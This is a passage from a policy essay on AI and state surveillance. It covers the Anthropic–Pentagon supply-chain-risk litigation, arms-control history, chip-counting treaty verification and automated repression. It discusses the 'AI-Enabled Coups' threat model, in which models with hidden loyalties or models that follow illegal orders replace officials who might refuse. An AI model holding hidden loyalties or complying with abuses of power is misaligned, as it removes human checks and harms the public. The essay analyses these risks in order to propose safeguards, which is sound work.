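The rulings are compatible on the older law, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of it, but they conflict over free speech. On that issue, Lin relied on the timing, the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and a memorandum in which Michael complained about the company's hostility "through the press". The appeals judges had already written in April that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

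The two courts also disagree about the technology. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it, and the government presented no evidence to the contrary in Lin's court. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. This is correct, but it applies equally to every other developer. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

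Officials did not always act as if the company were dangerous. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case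 Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

Nothing in the court record shows that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans, or that anyone there had China in mind. The claim that removing Claude makes such surveillance more likely is also an inference, though Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised these concerns. The evidence that the punishment frightened other companies is stronger. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 AI workers wrote that the punishment would discourage professional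 debate about AI's risks.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the norm against mass surveillance survived, because the Pentagon kept saying it did not want to break it. The case mainly shows that a company's contract is a weak safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the fight could not take this form in Europe. But the AI Act exempts national security, so it would not stop a European defence ministry from demanding the same terms.

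### Whether surveillance blocks agreement on catastrophic risk

Some politicians in democracies oppose negotiating about AI with a government whose use of it they condemn. Before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, the former prime minister Liz Truss urged the government to withdraw China's invitation because Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control". Britain did not withdraw the invitation, and China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of advanced AI alongside the United States and the EU. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not change its policies in Xinjiang to get either agreement.

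During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, while the Soviet government was sending dissidents to labour camps and psychiatric hospitals. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade to the freedom to emigrate, mainly for the sake of Soviet Jews. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement on those terms but kept negotiating over missiles, because both sides feared nuclear war more than they disliked each other's politics.

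However, the Soviet political system made agreements harder to check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions partly because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Moscow did not accept American inspectors living outside a missile factory until 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The case for a deal with China therefore depends more on whether others can check what it does than on whether its domestic policies are acceptable.

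One of the NSCAI slides quotes Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the 1972 treaty, complaining that he had supervised arms control with Russia but "we have no way of talking about this with AI". Governments now talk about it but have agreed to little. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year as the target for developing a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

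China did not sign the Paris Call, but neither did the United States, Google or Meta. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China signed the joint statement while the United States and Britain refused. Objections to Chinese surveillance cannot explain why the American government stayed out. Its officials had made the rivalry argument, saying that they did not want international rules to hold back American companies.

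China's proposals show how surveillance could complicate international agreements on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing based on levels of risk and for keeping AI under human control, which most democracies could accept. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. An agreement that included the terms on sovereignty and interference might protect a government from criticism of how it watches its own people. The risk seems real, but negotiators could avoid it by limiting a treaty to catastrophic risks and leaving out general language about sovereignty.

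### Checking chips without watching people

A treaty on advanced AI would need some way to catch cheats, and this may sound like a reason for more surveillance. But training a very capable model takes a great many specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips without knowing anything about the public. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

$$C = N \times f \times u \times t$$

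Here *N* is the number of chips, *f* is how many operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds.

Suppose a treaty requires inspections of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that a good chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second but runs at 40 per cent of that speed. A company with 30,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 96 days, while someone with ten chips would need almost 800 years, so inspectors could ignore people with laptops. The company's site would be hard to hide because it would use as much electricity as a town.

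Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could also check what the chips had been doing:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors choose a few chips and repeat a small part of the recorded training. If the developer's record is honest, the result will match the stored fingerprint.

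Inspectors could also check where a chip is by timing how fast it responds to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. The method locates equipment in a data centre rather than a person.

These checks would become more intrusive if a treaty tried to control how people use a model, because inspectors would then need to see what users typed. If better training methods eventually let developers build a dangerous model with only a few hundred chips, inspectors will also have to visit universities and small companies. Nick Bostrom (2019) argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that if almost anyone could cause mass destruction, preventing it might require watching everyone all the time. Controls on large data centres are partly a way to avoid choosing between that surveillance and the risk of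 mass destruction, but they may work only while training remains expensive.

China's domestic surveillance could hinder foreign inspections of the data centres that train advanced AI models. If Chinese police store their records there, officials may refuse to let inspectors in. American companies would also have secrets to protect. Keeping training sites separate from police systems would help, although no government has yet had to try it.

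### When software replaces officials

Even in Xinjiang, surveillance depended on 200,000 officials. The need for so many people has long limited repression, since a government must recruit them, pay them and trust them to obey. Advanced models can do a growing share of the reading that surveillance requires, and can act on what they read when they have access to other software.

If a city's million residents each sent 30 messages a day, averaging 15 words, they would write 450 million words a day. A fast reader might get through 120,000 words in a working day, so the police would need 3,750 readers to keep up. A language model would process the same messages as about 600 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, this would cost $300 a day.

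If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand residents of a city of a million each day, officers would have a thousand innocent people to visit, so automating the reading alone would not remove the need for staff. Fewer staff are needed when the software can also impose the penalty. Zhengzhou's officials did not need an officer at each door when they turned bank depositors' health codes red. An AI agent could similarly cancel a ticket or freeze an account, and write a different explanation to every person affected.

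*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Anyone who takes over a state has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Their refusal can matter a great deal. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, but many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly or held back, and lawmakers voted to end it within hours.

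Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate can now block abuses of power. They identify three dangers. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally, developers could build hidden loyalties into models that the government later uses, and a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. An elected leader could exploit any of these, so the argument applies to mature democracies as well as China.

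The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps have little evidence. It assumes that AI systems will become capable enough to replace officials and soldiers, that governments will put them in important positions, and that they will follow illegal orders. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a general reason to doubt the forecast, and slow adoption would give courts and legislatures time to react. It is less reassuring if a leader wants to remove those safeguards and doesn't mind mistakes.

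Another criticism is that AI may mislead rulers who rely on it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that people in autocracies hide what they think, so a model trained on their words will produce the answers the government wants. But a badly informed ruler can still use AI to punish people, including by mistake.

The evidence from current practice is mixed. Chinese censorship still needs human staff, but Shanghai's prosecutors already have to justify being more lenient than their software. In the United States, the tax agency's staff twice refused requests from immigration officers. A model that accepted any request with the right form attached would have granted them. Replacing staff who can refuse with models that comply is the most plausible way for advanced AI to weaken limits on surveillance in a democracy, and it could happen without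 any influence from China.

### Safeguards

A government that cites China as a reason to drop a privacy rule should have to say which capability the rule limits and how much dropping the rule would help. Legislators could ask for this in writing before they vote. The answer will often be that chips, electricity or skilled workers matter more, and a country can invest in all of those without weakening privacy.

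The exemptions for national security are harder to change, because some governments would leave an agreement rather than give them up. But national parliaments, acting on their own, could require a judge to approve any use of AI to search for people within the country, whichever agency carries it out, and require the number of approvals to be published each year. An independent inspector with access to secret files would have to check the figures, because an agency could keep searches out of the count by calling them something else.

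The Anthropic case suggests that limits on mass surveillance should be set in law instead of being left to suppliers. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build profiles of Americans from data it has bought. The rule would bind every agency and supplier, and it would address Hegseth's objection that a company should not hold a veto. Congress could also state that refusing a contract term does not make a supplier a security risk. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, as Lin's ruling allows. Until such laws exist, a developer's own terms are useful, but the public should not rely on them.

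Negotiators of an international AI agreement should specify what inspectors may and may not see. Inspectors would be allowed to see chip counts, electricity use and fingerprints of training runs, but not users' messages or identities. Negotiators should also avoid addressing whether domestic surveillance is legitimate, so that democracies can sign the agreement and still criticise surveillance in Xinjiang.

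For governments that use advanced models themselves, Davidson and colleagues recommend training the models to refuse to help with a seizure of power, having outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one institution access to the most capable systems. However, each additional user is another chance for theft or misuse. For routine records, a simpler rule would provide much of the protection. No AI system should be able to cut off a person's money, travel or benefits until a named official has looked at the case and signed the decision. The main advantage of this rule is that it would make punishing a million people slow and expensive.
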